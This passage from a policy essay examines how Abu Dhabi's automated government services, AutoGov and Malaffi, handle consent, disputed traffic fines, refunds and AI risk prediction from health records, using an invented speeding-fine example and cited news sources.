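The exceptions in Article 12 don't help much when software sends an instruction its owner would never have given. A recipient can't rely on a document if it knew, or should have known, that a technical failure during transmission had introduced an error. That exception covers a garbled fee but doesn't obviously cover an unwanted instruction that was transmitted accurately. Another exception protects a sender who gives timely notice that a document isn't theirs, but it doesn't extend to documents from the sender's own automated system.

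The law also allows authorities to infer from a person's conduct that they accept dealing electronically. Someone who has paid bills in TAMM for years has clearly accepted electronic services, but that is weak evidence that they have also agreed to let software decide when to pay.

### Illustration: a fine the owner meant to contest

TAMM already pays users' parking fines, sometimes before they ask, according to *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article in The Next Web. Suppose, as an invented example, that AutoGov does the same with speeding fines. A man whose car registration expires on 1 June has given AutoGov standing consent to renew it. On 4 May a radar records his car speeding while his brother is driving, and the police text the owner. On 15 May AutoGov finds that the fine is blocking the renewal, pays it and renews the registration. The owner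 notices the payment on his bank statement on 10 June.

By then he is probably too late to object. Abu Dhabi Police give a vehicle owner one month to claim that the fine was a mistake or that somebody else was driving, according to Gulf Today (2021). The limit comes from a 2017 ministerial resolution, which the UAE Government still lists as applying alongside the 2024 traffic law. The Gulf Today article counts the month from the text message in one passage and from the date of the fine in another, but in this case both give 4 June. Bayut's *Road rules rewind* gives 60 days for a TAMM service covering "transport violations". That may be a different type of fine, so the police's shorter limit is safer to rely on.

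The police told Khaleej Times that they presume an owner committed the offence if he doesn't object by the deadline. An unpaid fine reminds him to deal with it, but once the software has paid and the new registration has arrived, he has little reason to look at the fine. Automatic payment therefore makes him less likely to object in time.

If he had noticed on 20 May, he would still have been within the month, but the fine would already have been paid. The police statements on the deadline, including the one reported by Gulf News, concern people who fail to object and don't explain what happens to people who have paid. In Dubai, however, a driver who wants to contest a police fine through Dubai Public Prosecution must confirm that it hasn't been paid, according to Husain, in *UAE*, a Gulf News guide to disputing fines. A driver there could therefore no longer contest a fine this way once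 the software had paid it.

Car rental companies face much the same problem because they often pay fines for their customers. Swapp tells customers in *What if I want to contest a fine?* that if it has already paid, they must go to the traffic authority themselves. If the authority waives the fine, Swapp removes the charge. Friends Car Rental says the RTA refunds a paid fine when a dispute succeeds. This suggests that authorities sometimes reconsider paid fines, but neither company decides disputes, and RTA fines follow a different procedure from police fines.

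The Department of Government Enablement presumably couldn't cancel the fine, because that power lies with the traffic authorities. Drivers can also object through the Interior Ministry, where officials check the violation and the radar's settings before deciding, according to Gulf News' *Think you were fined by mistake?*. Checking the radar wouldn't help this owner, because it worked properly and his argument is about who was driving. In Dubai, Traffic Prosecution usually answers within 10 working days, and if it accepts the objection, the driver must then attend Traffic Court. Ajman Police take objections online after a UAE PASS login, according to Ajman Government's *Objection to Traffic Fines*.

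The owner might need to complain twice, to the police about the fine and to the department about the payment. The police could reject the first complaint because he has paid, and the department could reject the second because he consented to the renewal. He would reply that he agreed to renew a registration, not to admit an offence. This seems a good argument, but the rules on automated documents don't clearly settle the question.

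The simplest remedy is for the software to get the owner's approval before it pays any fine that the owner can still contest, as Mahboub may already do. A spending limit, such as the one in Dubai's 2018 renewal service, would be less useful because the software could still pay a small disputed fine without approval.

Asking creates a different problem, because the owner can't renew while the fine is unpaid. If he objects on 15 May and the police haven't decided by 1 June, his registration expires. He should be able to pay, renew and keep his right to object, with a refund if he wins. Dubai Municipality does something similar for its own fines and fees. According to its *Refund of Fines or Already Paid Fees*, people can apply for a refund free of charge with a receipt and their bank details. The service doesn't cover police traffic fines, but it shows that a UAE authority can take a payment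 first and refund it later.

### Malaffi and the limits of consent

It is harder for patients to find out what software has done with their medical records than to spot a wrong payment on a bank statement. Rashid reported that Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health information exchange, held 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities by August 2025. Licensed facilities must join unless they are exempt, and those that refuse may be unable to renew their licences.

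Abu Dhabi's rules let facilities share medical data through Malaffi without a patient's written consent. There is a good case for this, because an emergency doctor needs to know about an unconscious patient's allergies, and a record that leaves out half the hospitals can mislead. Even the federal data law, where it applies, allows organisations to process data without consent when they need it to provide health care.

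AI then uses the records to estimate risks such as diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Ruba Al Hassan, the Abu Dhabi official who described forgetting about her car registration, told Rashid that a doctor can review a patient's history and risk information before choosing a treatment. The doctor still makes the diagnosis, she said, "because the doctor can add context".

Rashid found it unclear what permission this analysis requires. Patients can ask the provider that collected their records to limit sharing, but it isn't clear whether they can refuse the AI analysis and still let doctors use the records for treatment. If they can't, a woman who objects only to a computer predicting her risk of heart failure would also have to hide her allergies from other hospitals. Few people would choose that, so a low number of refusals wouldn't mean that patients approved of the predictions.

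AutoGov is optional, according to Al Hassan, so residents can choose whether it handles their car registrations. They may not have the same choice about AI analysis of their health. AutoGov is also supposed to book routine health appointments. Abu Dhabi hasn't announced that it will use Malaffi's predictions for this, but if it did, a patient might learn from a calendar entry that software had flagged her as at risk of kidney disease. She should be able to accept automatic booking for an annual check-up without also accepting bookings based on such predictions.

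### Trust in the government and trust in the software

When Rashid asked why residents should trust the government to act for them, Al Hassan pointed to its record of completing projects and handling emergencies such as the pandemic. "We've proven time and time again that we can deliver on our promises," she said. That record is a reasonable argument for expecting AutoGov to work in most cases, and a government that builds services on time is also more likely to repair them.

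But a record of delivery is little evidence of how the services handle unusual cases, such as the man with the disputed fine. He needs to know how quickly someone will answer him and whether he will get his money back. The announcements of the three services don't include the number of mistaken payments, failed renewals or complaints, or how long it takes to correct an error. Independent researchers would need those figures, or a sample of cases, to judge whether people are right to trust the software.

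Rashid also cites Edelman's 2026 Trust Barometer, a survey in which 86% of people in the UAE said they trusted the government to "do the right thing", against 53% across 28 other countries. This suggests that many residents would be willing to try AutoGov, but it doesn't show that they would let it pay a bill without asking them. The UAE also restricts criticism of the government, and most residents are foreigners who need a visa to stay, so some people may have given a safer answer than they would have in private. Even if all 86% were sincere, their trust wouldn't be evidence that the software is accurate. High trust could make errors harder to find, because people who trust a system have less reason to check its payments.

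Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, argues that AI will free Abu Dhabi's government employees for more complex human tasks instead of replacing them. This could improve appeals. An employee who no longer processes routine renewals would have time to phone the car owner and ask who was driving. But the federal government wants its own AI project to lower costs, and any government with this aim will be tempted to save the salary instead. A good test would be whether the number of employees who handle disputes rises as the number who handle routine applications falls.

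Stanciuc argues that Abu Dhabi's model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Al Hassan gives this some support. She told Rashid that departments agree on the shared goal before meetings begin, and "there is no more fighting". Rashid attributes Abu Dhabi's progress partly to money and the authority to make departments take part. A democratic government usually has to persuade independent agencies, local councils and a parliament, any of which can refuse.

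The claim goes too far when applied to individual services, though. Austria is a democracy, and most parents there don't have to apply for the family allowance, so democracies can share records between offices and act on them automatically. They would find it harder to put more than 1,000 services into one app and make every department join within a few years. Some of the delay comes from people asking who may see the data and how to appeal, and it is useful to answer those questions before launch. Abu Dhabi can move faster because fewer people can hold it up, but as a result fewer people outside the government can force it to fix a service that treats somebody badly.

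Abu Dhabi gives residents some power of this kind in another part of TAMM. When someone reports a broken streetlight with a photo, the responsible department can't close the request until that person confirms the repair, according to Stanciuc. A similar rule would suit mistaken AutoGov payments, since the department couldn't mark a refund as complete before the money arrived. It would work less well for disputes over the fine itself, because a driver who had lost his objection could keep the case open indefinitely.
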